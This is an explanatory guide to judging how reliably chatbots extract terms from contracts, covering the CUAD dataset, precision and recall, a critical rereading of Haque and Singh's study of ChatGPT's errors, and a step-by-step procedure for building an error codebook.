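# Judging how reliably ChatGPT and other chatbots extract terms from contracts

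## What counts as a reliable extraction from a contract

Contract extraction means finding specified information in a contract, such as its end date, a limit on liability or a right to terminate, and reporting it in a usable form. Lawyers and their assistants have traditionally done this by reading. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in which a technology company plans to buy a video game maker. Before the sale, the buyer's lawyers search the seller's contracts for liabilities and check who owns the intellectual property. The search can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes it only confirms that nothing stands in the way of the sale. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now attempt the same job in minutes, but someone has to decide whether to rely on their answers.

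Each such answer is an extraction, a report of what a contract provides on a given point. When a person wants the same point from every contract in a pile, that point is a field, such as governing law or the notice period.

### How a contract is put together

A commercial contract usually begins by naming the parties and defining its terms. A definition fixes the meaning of a capitalised term throughout the document, so "Effective Date" in a later clause means the date given in its definition. Numbered clauses then grant rights, impose duties and allocate costs. A clause may contain an exception, called a carve-out, and may depend on another clause through a cross-reference such as "subject to Clause 10". The parties may later sign an amendment, a separate document that changes some of the wording and leaves the rest in force.

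Consider an invented agreement between two companies, Supplier and Customer. Section 8.2 reads:

> Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim, except for breach of Section 6 (Confidentiality).

Section 9.1 reads:

> Customer may terminate this Agreement for convenience on sixty (60) days' written notice after the first anniversary of the Effective Date.

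Terminating "for convenience" means ending the contract without having to show that the other side did anything wrong. The parties later signed Amendment No. 1, which replaces sixty with ninety.

Answering simple questions about this agreement requires reading more than one provision. To find the length of the notice period, a reader needs Section 9.1 and the amendment. To find the first day on which Customer can use the right, the reader also needs the definition of Effective Date. Whether Customer may send the notice before the anniversary, so that the notice period ends just afterwards, is a matter of interpretation. To find the limit on liability, the reader needs both Section 8.2 and Section 6, because Section 6 determines which claims are exempt from the limit. The contract alone doesn't provide a dollar amount for the cap, because the cap is a formula that depends on fees found in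 accounting records outside the contract.

Berger (2016), in *Context-oriented interpretation*, a commentary on a principle of international commercial law, explains that nobody should interpret a clause in isolation, because clauses connect with one another and several documents may together make up one contract, whether or not there is any indication of which prevails. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, contains the same rule. Under it, a reader interprets a writing as a whole and reads all the writings that belong to one transaction together. A ruling published by North Dakota Courts applies a version of both requirements from that state's code.

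The rule can be hard to follow. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, suggest that one reason even experts overlook passages when marking up contracts may be that relevant information is scattered across long documents. Cross-references and amendments each add a step for software. The contract tool in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) has a separate prompt that tells the model to list every other clause that a given clause refers to, explicitly or implicitly. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes incorporating amendments into a main contract as a further challenge for language models.

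### Four kinds of extraction

People ask for extractions in different forms, and the form affects what can go wrong.

A quoted span is an exact stretch of the contract's text. Liu and colleagues asked for spans by prompting each model to return only the sentences that answer the question, or else the words "no related clause". A span keeps the parties' own wording, and anyone can search the document for it. One span is not enough when the answer is in two places. In the example, the full quotation for the notice period is Section 9.1 together with the sentence of the amendment that changes it.

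A value is a short item such as "ninety days", "New York" or a date. People want values because they can go straight into a spreadsheet or calendar, but a value leaves out the surrounding terms. "Ninety days", for example, would omit a condition that the right to end the contract early begins only after the first year. Each field also needs a careful definition. Many contracts set one notice period for ending the contract early and another for stopping an automatic renewal, and a column headed "notice period" could hold either.

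A yes-or-no answer is the easiest to score but shows the least about how the chatbot reached it. If a chatbot is asked whether Customer can terminate without cause, and the contract allows it, "yes" is correct even when the chatbot relied on the wrong clause or only on the fact that most service contracts allow it.

A structured right or duty breaks a clause into labelled parts. Haque and Singh use five of them. The first is the type: a commitment (something a party must do), a prohibition, an authorization (something it may do) or a power (an act that changes the legal relation itself, such as ending it). Then come the subject, who holds the right or bears the duty; the object, the party on the other side; the antecedent, the condition that brings the right or duty into force; and the consequent, what then happens or must happen. Section 9.1, as amended, comes out like this:

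- Type: power
- Subject: Customer
- Object: Supplier
- Antecedent: the first anniversary of the Effective Date has passed, and Customer has given ninety days' written notice
- Consequent: the Agreement ends

Even here the right answer can be debatable. Haque and Singh gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) a real clause that let a company called Rogers terminate on sixty days' notice. ChatGPT labelled it an authorization, and Haque and Singh present this as fully correct, although under their own definitions termination is usually a power.

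Putting a clause into structured form shows how many details one sentence can contain. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that must compensate a buyer for certain claims. An extraction has to preserve the verb ("shall", which makes it a duty), the exception, the range of products covered and the date before which the supplier must have made them. Omitting any of these changes the duty. An end date, by contrast, is usually a single item that a reader can compare with the page.

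### Why a quotation may not be a copy

When a chatbot quotes a contract, its language model generates the quotation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as it does the rest of the answer, instead of copying the text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question, the contract and the answer so far, and the software picks the next token from those probabilities. Because the contract is part of the input, its wording is very probable, and the quotation usually comes close to it.

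*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three small open models quote a source word for word. The researchers gave the models passages on medicine, aeronautics and general knowledge, asked questions about them, and told the models to put quoted evidence in brackets. Between 37% and 96% of the bracketed passages occurred word for word in the source, depending on the model and the set of questions. The share rose to 98% or more when the researchers altered the software so that, inside brackets, the models could pick only tokens that continue a stretch of the source. Users cannot add this restriction through a prompt alone.

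Larger commercial models also alter text they quote. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports that models' quotations of parents matched the interview transcript exactly 95% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, 47% for GPT-5.4 and 41% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test covered only ten transcripts, the instructions did not demand exact wording, and ignoring punctuation raised both lower figures to 59%. Neither experiment used contracts, so these percentages show that current models can alter quoted text, but they don't measure how often a chatbot alters a contract clause.

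Most alterations of this sort are harmless, but a few matter in a contract, where replacing "shall" with "may" turns a duty into an option. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *BLT*, tested for this kind of error. They made one small change to a section of United States law, such as moving a number by one or swapping "shall" and "may", then put the changed text in the prompt and asked for its exact wording. A model that reproduced the published law from its training data would give the old version. With short texts, Claude 3.5 returned the changed wording 97% of the time and GPT-4-turbo 77%. Those models are now outdated, and the test was in one respect easier than a real amendment because the new wording was already in the text, whereas Amendment No. 1 is a separate document that somebody has to find and apply.

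Software can catch altered quotations after extraction. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which used a language model to pull passages from criminal-court opinions, reports occasional invented text, particularly around special characters and rare legal terms. Matching the output against the original eliminated the invented text.

### Accuracy, completeness and faithfulness

Suppose a chatbot answers that Customer must give sixty days' notice, and quotes Section 9.1 word for word. A search of the agreement finds the quotation, and the answer follows from it. But the notice actually required is ninety days, so anyone who acts on the answer will give too little.

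"Correct" covers three different properties. An answer is accurate if it is true of the whole contract, including amendments. It is faithful if the text it relies on supports each of its statements; Signé and colleagues similarly define faithfulness as the absence of divergence between the output and its supporting context. It is complete if it includes everything that belongs in it. "Sixty days" is faithful to Section 9.1 but inaccurate for the contract as amended. The answer is still inaccurate if the user never uploaded the amendment and the chatbot had no access to it, but the remedy in that case is to fix the set of files.

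An answer can also be accurate but unfaithful to the text it cites. For example, "ninety days" may be the correct term, but if the answer cites only Section 9.1, the cited text gives sixty. A checker who opens the original agreement would reject the answer or, worse, change it to sixty.

Completeness matters most for exceptions. The extraction "Supplier's liability is limited to the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim" repeats most of Section 8.2 but omits the carve-out for confidentiality. A customer whose trade secrets have leaked would conclude that it could recover at most a year's fees, when the contract sets no such limit for that claim.

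### The CUAD dataset

Measuring any of this across many contracts requires an answer key, a set of correct answers made by human experts for scoring the extractions. Many studies of chatbots and contracts use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (*CUAD*), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published with The Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts. It holds 510 contracts of 25 types, in which the annotators marked 13,101 clauses under 41 headings. For each heading and each contract, the key contains the spans of text that a lawyer should look at, or nothing if the contract has no such clause. Many headings also have a yes-or-no answer.

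Law students marked the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training, using more than a hundred pages of written rules. They searched by keyword for clauses they had missed, reviewed the results heading by heading, and settled doubtful cases with experienced lawyers. A commercial review tool, eBrevia, then listed further candidates, and the team added the correct ones. The marked text makes up about 10% of a contract on average, and the text for a single heading about 0.25%, which is a couple of lines in an average contract of some eighteen pages.

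The headings come with short descriptions that affect the correct answer. "Cap on Liability" applies if the contract limits what a party can recover. "Uncapped Liability" applies if a party's liability has no limit, even if only for one type of breach, such as a breach of confidentiality. Section 8.2 of the example is therefore a "yes" under both headings, though a chatbot given only their names might reasonably treat them as opposites.

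CUAD's contracts come from EDGAR, the public filing system of the United States Securities and Exchange Commission, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most. Some contract types are rare in the dataset, which has only three non-compete agreements according to COHUBICOL's independent description, *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD)*. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left CUAD out partly because its annotations seemed to need rechecking. Each label marks text inside one contract file, so a score on CUAD cannot show whether a chatbot would have applied an amendment in a separate document.

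"Tested on CUAD" can also mean quite different tasks, and a high score on one is little evidence of how well a model would do on the others. Liu and colleagues gave each model a whole contract to search. Hazy Research's *cuad_expiration_date*, one of the tests in the LegalBench collection, removes the search by presenting single clauses already cut from the contract, and the model decides whether each one gives the date on which the initial term expires. *MExAS* (2026) drops 2,706 items shorter than eight words, mostly names, dates and titles, and turns the remaining clauses into separate documents. The task is then to find all those that belong under one heading.

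### Counting what a search finds

If a contract contains the clause a chatbot is looking for, the chatbot either finds it (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative). If the contract does not contain the clause, the chatbot either fabricates one (a false positive) or correctly reports that it is absent (a true negative). Missing a clause is an omission, and so is leaving out a detail that the contract contains. Published counts of fabrications can include real passages that the chatbot filed under the wrong heading, because studies usually count any clause reported where the answer key has none.

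A reliable extraction finds the right clause and states its contents correctly. A chatbot makes a content error when it finds the right clause but misstates what is in it. Yadav and Gurugubelli tested the two separately on all 510 CUAD contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and reported 11.8% of those that were absent, so it agreed with the answer key on presence or absence 88.3% of the time. But among the clauses it found, a second language model acting as grader marked 51.8% as differing in substance from the key. That figure probably overstates the errors that would trouble a lawyer, because the grader was instructed to fail an answer if any condition appeared only in the answer or only in the key, and no human checked its verdicts. Even so, the results show that a score for finding clauses should not be read as a score for stating them correctly.

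Another weakness of the 88.3% is that it measures the share of all searches with the right outcome, often called "accuracy" in papers, and most searches have nothing to find. According to Liu and colleagues, 70% of the questions in the CUAD test set have no matching clause, so a program that always answered "no related clause" would score 70% without finding any clauses.

Researchers therefore prefer measures that leave out the clauses rightly reported absent. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of items in the contracts that the chatbot found:

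$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{found}}{\text{found} + \text{fabricated}} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{found}}{\text{found} + \text{missed}}$$

F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the termination-for-convenience clause in each of 20 contracts, 10 of which have one. The chatbot reports 12 clauses, of which nine are correct and three are fabricated. It misses one real clause and correctly reports none in the other seven contracts. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75. Recall is 9/10, or 0.90. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65, or about 0.82. Adding 100 contracts that have no such clause, all answered correctly, would raise the share of correct answers from 80% to 97% but leave F1 unchanged.

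Now suppose that for two of the nine clauses, the chatbot gives a notice period of sixty days, although an amendment has changed it to ninety. Whether those two still count as found depends on the matching rule, which decides when an extraction agrees with the answer key. If the rule requires only the right clause, the scores stay the same. If it also requires the right number of days, only seven of the twelve reported items are correct, so precision drops to 0.58, recall to 0.70 and F1 to 0.64.

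## Reading the answers closely to find what goes wrong

Precision, recall and F1 measure how many answers were wrong, but they don't describe the mistakes. A chatbot that leaves out notice periods can have the same F1 as one that reports options as duties. A more specific question may be enough to fix the first problem, while the second may require a person to check every "may" and "shall". To find out which mistakes a chatbot makes, somebody has to read its answers beside the contract and write down what is wrong with them, which researchers call qualitative evaluation.

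In 2024, Haque and Singh closely read GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about contracts to find what went wrong. That model is now several generations old, so its errors don't show how well a current one would do, but the method is still usable. The study prints six of the model's answers in full, next to the clauses they came from, so anyone can repeat the reading. Several of the published verdicts on the answers look doubtful on a second reading.

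### How the study worked

Haque and Singh study software agents that act for companies. Such an agent needs a precise account of what its company owes to others, so they wanted contracts in structured form. They took clauses from CUAD on four subjects: termination for convenience, services after termination, change of control (a change in who owns or runs a company), and rights of first refusal, offer or negotiation, which give one party the first chance at a deal. Three of these had been among the six hardest headings for DeBERTa, an earlier language model. They drew 100 clauses at random, then picked 50 more by searching for words such as "and", "or", "upon" and "unless", which often introduce complicated conditions.

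CUAD's annotators had already located the clauses, so ChatGPT did not have to find them. It received each clause with a prompt but without the rest of the contract. The prompt defined the five parts of a structured right or duty, and ChatGPT had to fill in those parts for each right or duty in the clause.

Haque and Singh developed this prompt by running drafts on a few clauses, comparing the output with the answers they expected, and revising. With early versions, ChatGPT often named the right two companies but in the wrong roles. In a commitment, the subject promises something to the object, while in a prohibition, the object forbids the subject to do something. Adding these explanations of the roles to the definitions reduced the mix-ups. Rewording the prompt made little difference. The researchers don't say whether the final 150 clauses included the ones they used for revision. If so,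 the model may have scored slightly better than it would on new clauses.

They set the temperature to 0 and then read the answers. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer.

### The errors they describe

By Haque and Singh's account, ChatGPT handled many of the clauses well. They illustrate its recurring faults with examples.

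The first fault is that ChatGPT gives a term the wrong type. One clause said that, after a change in control, a party "may terminate the JSMA immediately" by delivering written notice. ChatGPT reported both an authorization to terminate and a commitment to terminate. The commitment is wrong because "may" leaves the choice to the party. A company that relied on this answer would think it had to end the agreement. ChatGPT often added a commitment to clauses that contained only an authorization.

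Other answers got the elements wrong. One clause let each party assign the agreement (transfer it to somebody else) when selling its business, "provided that the assignee assumes in writing" the obligations that come with it. ChatGPT put the assignment in the antecedent and the written promise in the consequent. They should be the other way round, because assignment is the permitted act and the promise is its condition. ChatGPT also named the assignee as the object, but the object should be the other party to the agreement, which gives the permission.

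ChatGPT sometimes overlooked details. For example, one agreement was to run until March 18, 2021, unless either party ended it sooner on thirty days' written notice. ChatGPT extracted three rights and duties from this provision, but none of them included the date or the thirty days.

In the example of hallucination, which means output with no basis in the input, ChatGPT expanded "VS", a company's abbreviated name in a contract clause, to "Vendor Services". The company was VirtualScopics, a medical imaging provider. The clause comes from PPD and VirtualScopics' *Strategic Alliance Agreement* (2010), which defines "VS" in its opening lines. ChatGPT was given only the one sentence, so it should have left the abbreviation as it was.

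ChatGPT also misread words such as "and". One agreement allowed a company called MusclePharm to assign it in a change of control if the acquirer had similar or greater financial resources and took on MusclePharm's obligations in writing before the deal closed. ChatGPT treated the first condition as the "if" part of an if-then statement and the second as the "then" part. Haque and Singh suggest first using a separate prompt to break up the logic of such clauses, but they did not try it.

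Finally, ChatGPT left some elements empty, most often the subject or object and less often the antecedent. An empty antecedent can be correct, since many duties apply unconditionally. In *Extracting Normative Relationships from Business Contracts* (2014), the source of the later study's definitions, Gao and Singh found no condition in 788 of 838 rights and duties from manufacturing contracts, although they searched mainly for conditions introduced by "if" or "unless". The empty antecedent in the MusclePharm answer was a mistake. ChatGPT reported a duty to make sure that the acquirer took on the obligations and gave its antecedent as "None explicitly stated", but the duty applied only when there was an assignment.

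### Checking the verdicts against the clauses

Haque and Singh accept "authorization" for the Rogers clause, a right to terminate on notice, although they say themselves that termination is usually a power. Nothing in the clause suggests an exception. They had even told ChatGPT in the prompt that a power changes existing rights and duties. In an earlier study, Gao and Singh use a nearly identical sentence, about a company that may terminate a contract without cause, as an example of a power. Haque and Singh also accept "authorization" for the right to terminate the JSMA.

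Assignment raises the same problem. It changes who owes what to whom, so it looks like a power by the study's own test, yet Haque and Singh describe the first assignment clause as containing only an authorization. People have trouble with the distinction too. In *A Gray Box Conceptual Model for Accountability and Ethics in Business Contracts*, Singh and Gao (2021) asked 32 computer science students to mark the kinds of clause in real contracts, and power and authorization were among the labels they often confused. The distinction matters for software that tracks which duties are still in force, but not for a manager who only wants to know whether Rogers can leave.

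The invented name is only one of the problems with the VS clause. The clause begins "VS shall not refer that opportunity to any other third party provider" and then makes an exception if PPD, the other company, declines to bid or does not offer the service. The table compares ChatGPT's answer with one that the agreement supports.

| Part | ChatGPT's answer | What the agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
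| Type | Prohibition and commitment | Prohibition |
| Subject | VS (Vendor Services) | VS (VirtualScopics) |
| Object | Any other third party provider | PPD |
| Antecedent | PPD declines to bid or does not offer the service | PPD offers the service and has not declined to bid |
| Consequent | VS shall not refer the opportunity to another provider | VS refers the opportunity to another provider (the forbidden act) |

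Haque and Singh call the commitment correct and the prohibition incorrect. But they define a prohibition as somebody forbidding the subject to do something, and "shall not" is a standard way of forbidding. Gao and Singh's example of a prohibition is a very similar sentence, in which a company "shall not issue a press release" about its partner without the partner's consent.

A narrow defence of the verdict is that ChatGPT put "shall not" inside the consequent. A promise not to refer is a commitment in form, whereas a prohibition on not referring would amount to a duty to refer. But Gao and Singh also put "shall not" in the consequents of prohibitions and still labelled them prohibitions. The later study gives no reason for its verdict.

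The error in the antecedent matters more. Under the contract, VS may not refer the work elsewhere unless PPD declines to bid or does not offer the service. ChatGPT dropped "unless" and kept the words after it. Combined with the consequent, its answer means that VS may not refer the work elsewhere if PPD declines. This reverses the rule, which lets VS go elsewhere once PPD declines. If VS relied on this answer, it would hold back referrals when the contract permits them, and it would not learn when the ban applies. Haque and Singh discuss the invented name and the two types but not the reversal.

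A reader could easily miss a dropped "unless", because dropping "if" from an antecedent does no harm when the heading "antecedent" already marks the condition. But "unless" also contains a negation, so removing it requires negating what follows, changing "declines or does not offer" to "has not declined and does offer". Gao and Singh avoided the problem by leaving "unless" in the antecedents they listed.

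The wrong object also receives no comment. In the full agreement, the sentence before this one requires VS to refer opportunities for clinical research services to PPD as soon as possible. The ban on going elsewhere protects PPD, so VS owes it to PPD. The earlier sentence also explains what "that opportunity" means, but ChatGPT did not have it. It is fair to distinguish the errors caused by missing context from the reversal, which ChatGPT could have avoided using the text it had.

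The other examples contain smaller errors. Haque and Singh write that the two JSMA answers differ in their antecedents, but both are printed as "Change in Control". Neither answer includes the written notice that the clause requires, although the researchers count missing notice as an error in the agreement that ran to March 2021. For that agreement, they discuss only the missing details and don't mention that ChatGPT reported a single right to terminate as a commitment, an authorization and a power, again confusing "may" with "must". The MusclePharm answer omits the permission to assign the agreement. Each example is meant to illustrate one kind of error, which may be why the others went unmentioned. A count based only on the errors discussed would be too low.

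### What the study leaves unmeasured

Haque and Singh give no error counts. They write that faults occurred "often" or "sometimes", so a reader can't work out how many of the 150 clauses ChatGPT got right, or how often it reversed a condition. They noticed more errors in clauses with redactions, where a company had blanked out confidential terms before filing the contract, but they give no figures for that either. Even a total count would probably overstate the error rate for clauses of these kinds, because only 100 of the clauses were chosen at random and the other 50 were added because they looked hard.

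Haque and Singh also don't report how many people judged the answers or how far those people agreed. The doubtful verdicts suggest that a second reader would have disagreed at least some of the time. The study doesn't rate how serious the errors are, so it lists a wrongly expanded abbreviation and a reversed rule without ranking them. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024), another early study of ChatGPT, did count errors and weight them by severity. It found that adding three examples to a bare prompt cut the total weight from 177 to 64. Haque and Singh also found that better prompts helped, but they have no comparable figure.

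### Newer models

In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026) examined the wrong answers of more recent chatbots. They gave ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini-3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten simplified life-insurance contracts and 58 situations, such as a death by suicide thirteen months after the policy began. For each situation under each contract, the chatbot had to answer "covered", "denied" or "not applicable" and quote a supporting passage. Claude matched the answer key in 88% of the 580 cases, ChatGPT in 73% and Gemini in 65%. Claude had written the first drafts of the contracts, which may have helped it.

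The most common mismatch involved requests that the contract did not address. One contract, for example, has no clause on policy loans, so the answer key classes a loan request as "not applicable". All three chatbots answered "denied", citing the missing clause. Such mismatches made up 207 of the 430 wrong answers. Mridul and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had not necessarily missed any text and were applying a different rule. For a customer who wants to borrow, the two answers mean much the same thing. If they counted as one answer, the share of wrong answers across the three chatbots would fall from about 25% to about 12%.

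Close reading also revealed a fault that the scores don't capture. One situation applied only to policies covering two people. For it, ChatGPT marked nearly all ten contracts as "covered" and Gemini marked most as "denied". Both often supported their answers with irrelevant phrases such as "term life insurance".

Some entries in the answer key are questionable. In one situation, a drunk driver dies in a crash and the family claims an accidental death benefit. The key lists "covered" for most contracts, because they don't exclude deaths involving alcohol and the ordinary death benefit is payable. But these contracts include no accidental death benefit, as Mridul and colleagues also explain, so a chatbot that answered "not applicable" had a reasonable case.

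Confusion of "may" with "must" still occurs. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) used GPT-5 to verify duties that simpler software had extracted from United States environmental regulations. The researchers audited 66 of them and rated three as bad, all with the same fault. Sentences beginning "EPA may publish", which give the Environmental Protection Agency a choice, were recorded as duties on the companies it regulates. GPT-5 did not catch the mistake, though the simpler software may have introduced it, and the texts were regulations rather than contracts.

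Larger studies tend to have a model read the answers. Yadav and Gurugubelli had a model grader label each content error from a fixed list, and it labeled 62% to 71% of the errors "scope", depending on the model tested. That label is so broad that it gives little idea of what to fix.

### A procedure for repeating the reading

The steps below work for a few dozen contracts and need no special software. They draw on *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), a guide that adapts methods from social research for people who build products with language models.

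Reviewers should start with a random sample of the contracts somebody intends to rely on. They should add a separate batch of hard cases, as Haque and Singh did, and keep the two sets of results apart. They should also set aside any clauses used to improve the prompt. The sample should include contracts that lack the clause in question, since fabrications show up there. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied items.

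The next step is to write down the expected answer before looking at the chatbot's. This takes longer, but a reader who sees a fluent answer first may check only whether it sounds right. For the VS clause, someone who had already written "PPD offers the service and has not declined to bid" would have seen at once that ChatGPT's antecedent was the opposite. The expected answer should come from the whole contract, including definitions and amendments, even if the chatbot saw only part of it. If the wording supports two readings, the expected answer should include both.

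Someone who knows contracts should then compare the answers and note what is wrong in ordinary words, without trying to classify it. A useful note might read: "Bans referrals after PPD declines, but that is when the contract allows them." Husain and Shankar advise going through at least 30 items unaided before considering suggestions from an AI agent. They also recommend that beginners note only the first failure in each item, because one failure can cause the next. That suits a chatbot that works through a task in stages. But in a contract extraction, a wrong object and a reversed condition can be unrelated, so it is better to note every separate fault, which they also permit.

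More than one person can take notes at this stage. *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) explains that such note-taking aims to gather a wide range of observations, so measuring how often readers agree is a poor way to judge it.

The next step is to group the notes into a codebook, a written list of error types with a definition for each. Grouping can take a lot of work. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of how models handle text shown as images, GPT-5.2 proposed descriptions for 1,000 errors and produced 415 initial labels. People reviewed every proposed change, and a human expert did the final grouping. A sample of 100 contract answers will yield far fewer labels.

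Definitions should describe what is wrong with the answer and leave out guesses about the cause. Haque and Singh's kinds mix the two. In both assignment clauses ChatGPT exchanged the permitted act for a condition, but one example appears under "incorrect norm elements" and the other under "incorrect parsing of conjunctions". Two careful readers could easily file the same error in different places. A codebook built from the study's printed answers might begin like this:

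| Kind of error | Definition | Leave out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option reported as a duty | The answer makes an act compulsory that the contract leaves to a party's choice | Real duties assigned to the wrong party | The "commitment" to terminate the JSMA |
| Condition reversed | The answer applies a rule where the contract lifts it, or lifts it where it applies | Conditions missing altogether | VS barred from referring work after PPD declines |
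| Condition missing | The answer omits something that has to happen first | Blanks where the contract sets no condition | No written notice in the JSMA answers |
| Condition reported as the act | The answer gives a condition as the thing permitted or required | Acts reported correctly but with the wrong party | The acquirer's written promise in the MusclePharm answer |

One answer can have several of these errors. The JSMA answer has two.

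A second reader now applies the codebook to the same answers without seeing the first reader's labels, and the two discuss every difference. (The section on answer keys covers how to measure their agreement.) Sometimes one of them has made a mistake, but often a definition is too vague. For *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), two researchers built an error codebook for cases where their AI tool and human coders had labelled a text differently. The most common causes were incomplete label definitions and annotations that did not follow the agreed scheme.

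The expected answers may also need correcting. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), researchers read through a model's errors, then tightened their own rules and changed some of the human labels. In *PolicyKG* (2026), three people had agreed closely on a sample of rules from a university's policies, yet a later review of disagreements changed 12 of the 443 labels. Ten sentences containing "may" turned out to be duties, and two containing "may not" turned out to be prohibitions. For example, "may" gives nobody permission in a sentence such as "Students must pay any charges that may apply". The readers should base corrections to expected answers on the contract's wording and keep a record of them.

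Reading can stop when further answers reveal no new kinds of error and require no changes to the definitions, a point researchers call saturation. Saturation applies only to the sample, which can miss rare errors. If a kind of error occurs in one contract out of 200, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of missing it ($0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$). A different chatbot, prompt or type of contract can also produce new kinds of error, so each requires a fresh batch of answers.

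Once the codebook is stable, the readers can count how often each kind of error occurs, using only the random batch. Husain and Shankar also let an AI agent search the remaining answers for likely repeats of errors already found, with a person accepting or rejecting each suggestion. This collects examples quickly, but a search aimed at errors will find more of them than a random sample would, so the readers can't use its results to estimate the error rate.

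## Sorting errors by type, direction and seriousness

A codebook developed from one batch of answers may not fit other batches. To compare two chatbots, or one chatbot before and after a change of prompt, reviewers need error categories that work for any clause in any contract. They also need to know whether a chatbot's errors are mostly omissions or additions, and how much harm those errors could do.

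### Classifying a wrong answer

A reviewer can classify most wrong answers by checking them in a fixed order. The reviewer first checks whether the contract contains the clause and whether the chatbot reported one. A mismatch is a detection error, either a fabrication or an omission. If the clause exists and the chatbot found it, the reviewer compares the details, and any wrong number, date, party or condition is a content error. Last, the reviewer reads the passage the answer cites. If the answer is right but the passage doesn't support it, that is a support error.

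The idea of a support error comes from legal research. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 questions on American law to commercial research tools that cite cases and statutes. They graded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then graded the correct answers as grounded (the cited sources support the answer), misgrounded (they don't) or ungrounded (the answer cites nothing for its main points). Incorrect and misgrounded answers both counted as hallucinations, which made up 17% to 33% of answers, depending on the tool. To test the definitions, a new grader who had seen only the written criteria regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original graders' final verdict on 85% of them.

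The scheme needs two changes for contracts. Magesh and colleagues compared answers with current law, but they suggest that studies of contract analysis should compare answers with the document the user supplied. They also graded an answer as correct if its only fault was that it didn't address the whole question. Under that rule, a grader might pass an answer that gives a liability cap but omits its carve-out. In contract extraction, that omission has to count as an error.

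The table below classifies ten wrong answers about the invented agreement between Supplier and Customer. The last column gives the relevant terms, as amended. The agreement has no renewal clause.

| Answer | Error | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|---|
| "The Agreement renews automatically each year." | Detection: fabrication | Nothing on renewal |
| "The Agreement does not limit Supplier's liability." | Detection: omission | A cap in Section 8.2 |
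| "Customer must give sixty days' notice." | Content: number | Ninety days |
| "The right to terminate starts on the Effective Date." | Content: date | It starts after the first anniversary |
| "Customer shall terminate after the first anniversary." | Content: "may" against "shall" | Customer has a choice |
| "After the first anniversary, Customer may terminate at once." | Content: condition | Ninety days' written notice first |
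| "Supplier never owes more than the last twelve months' fees." | Content: carve-out | No cap for breaches of Section 6 (Confidentiality) |
| "The cap applies only to claims for late delivery." | Content: scope | It applies to all claims except those under Section 6 |
| "Either party may terminate for convenience." | Content: party | Only Customer may |
| "Ninety days", citing Section 9.1 alone | Support | The ninety comes from Amendment No. 1 |

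Leaving out a carve-out counts as a content error here, although it is an omission in the ordinary sense, because the chatbot did find the clause. The remedy is also different than for a missed clause, since someone who knows that a cap exists can go back and read it, which a person who believes there is no cap has no reason to do.

An answer with several errors should get a code for each, because recording only one distorts the counts. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of AI agents doing legal work, software sorted graders' comments by keyword and put each comment in the first category that matched, starting with numbers and dates. A comment that mentioned both a wrong amount and a missing citation counted only under numbers and dates. That category accounted for 16.5% of the failures and missing sources for 4.0%, so the 4.0% figure for missing sources is probably too low.

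Sometimes the contract itself contains the error. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) pairs common drafting flaws with American court cases, one of them about a contract that gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach. A correct extraction reports the conflict instead of giving only one of the numbers, and reviewers need a separate error category for answers that omit it.

The list of error categories should be no longer than the work requires. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) had models classify how later court decisions treated earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable label 65% of the time with the detailed scheme and 79% after the researchers merged the labels into five groups. Some of the lost distinctions, such as "criticized" against "questioned", make little practical difference to a lawyer. Similarly, a team that would fix missing conditions and missing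 carve-outs with the same prompt change can count them together.

Some differences between an answer and the answer key are not errors. Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, compared paragraphs of legal analysis written by language models with the paragraphs in the original court documents. They call every difference a gap and sort gaps into three kinds, of which only the first two count as hallucinations. An intrinsic gap is a failure to follow the instructions or the preceding text, such as repetition or the wrong citation format. In a citation content mismatch, the model misreports a cited case or invents one. In a target mismatch, the model arranges the material differently from the original but acceptably, for instance by discussing cases one by one where the original cites them together.

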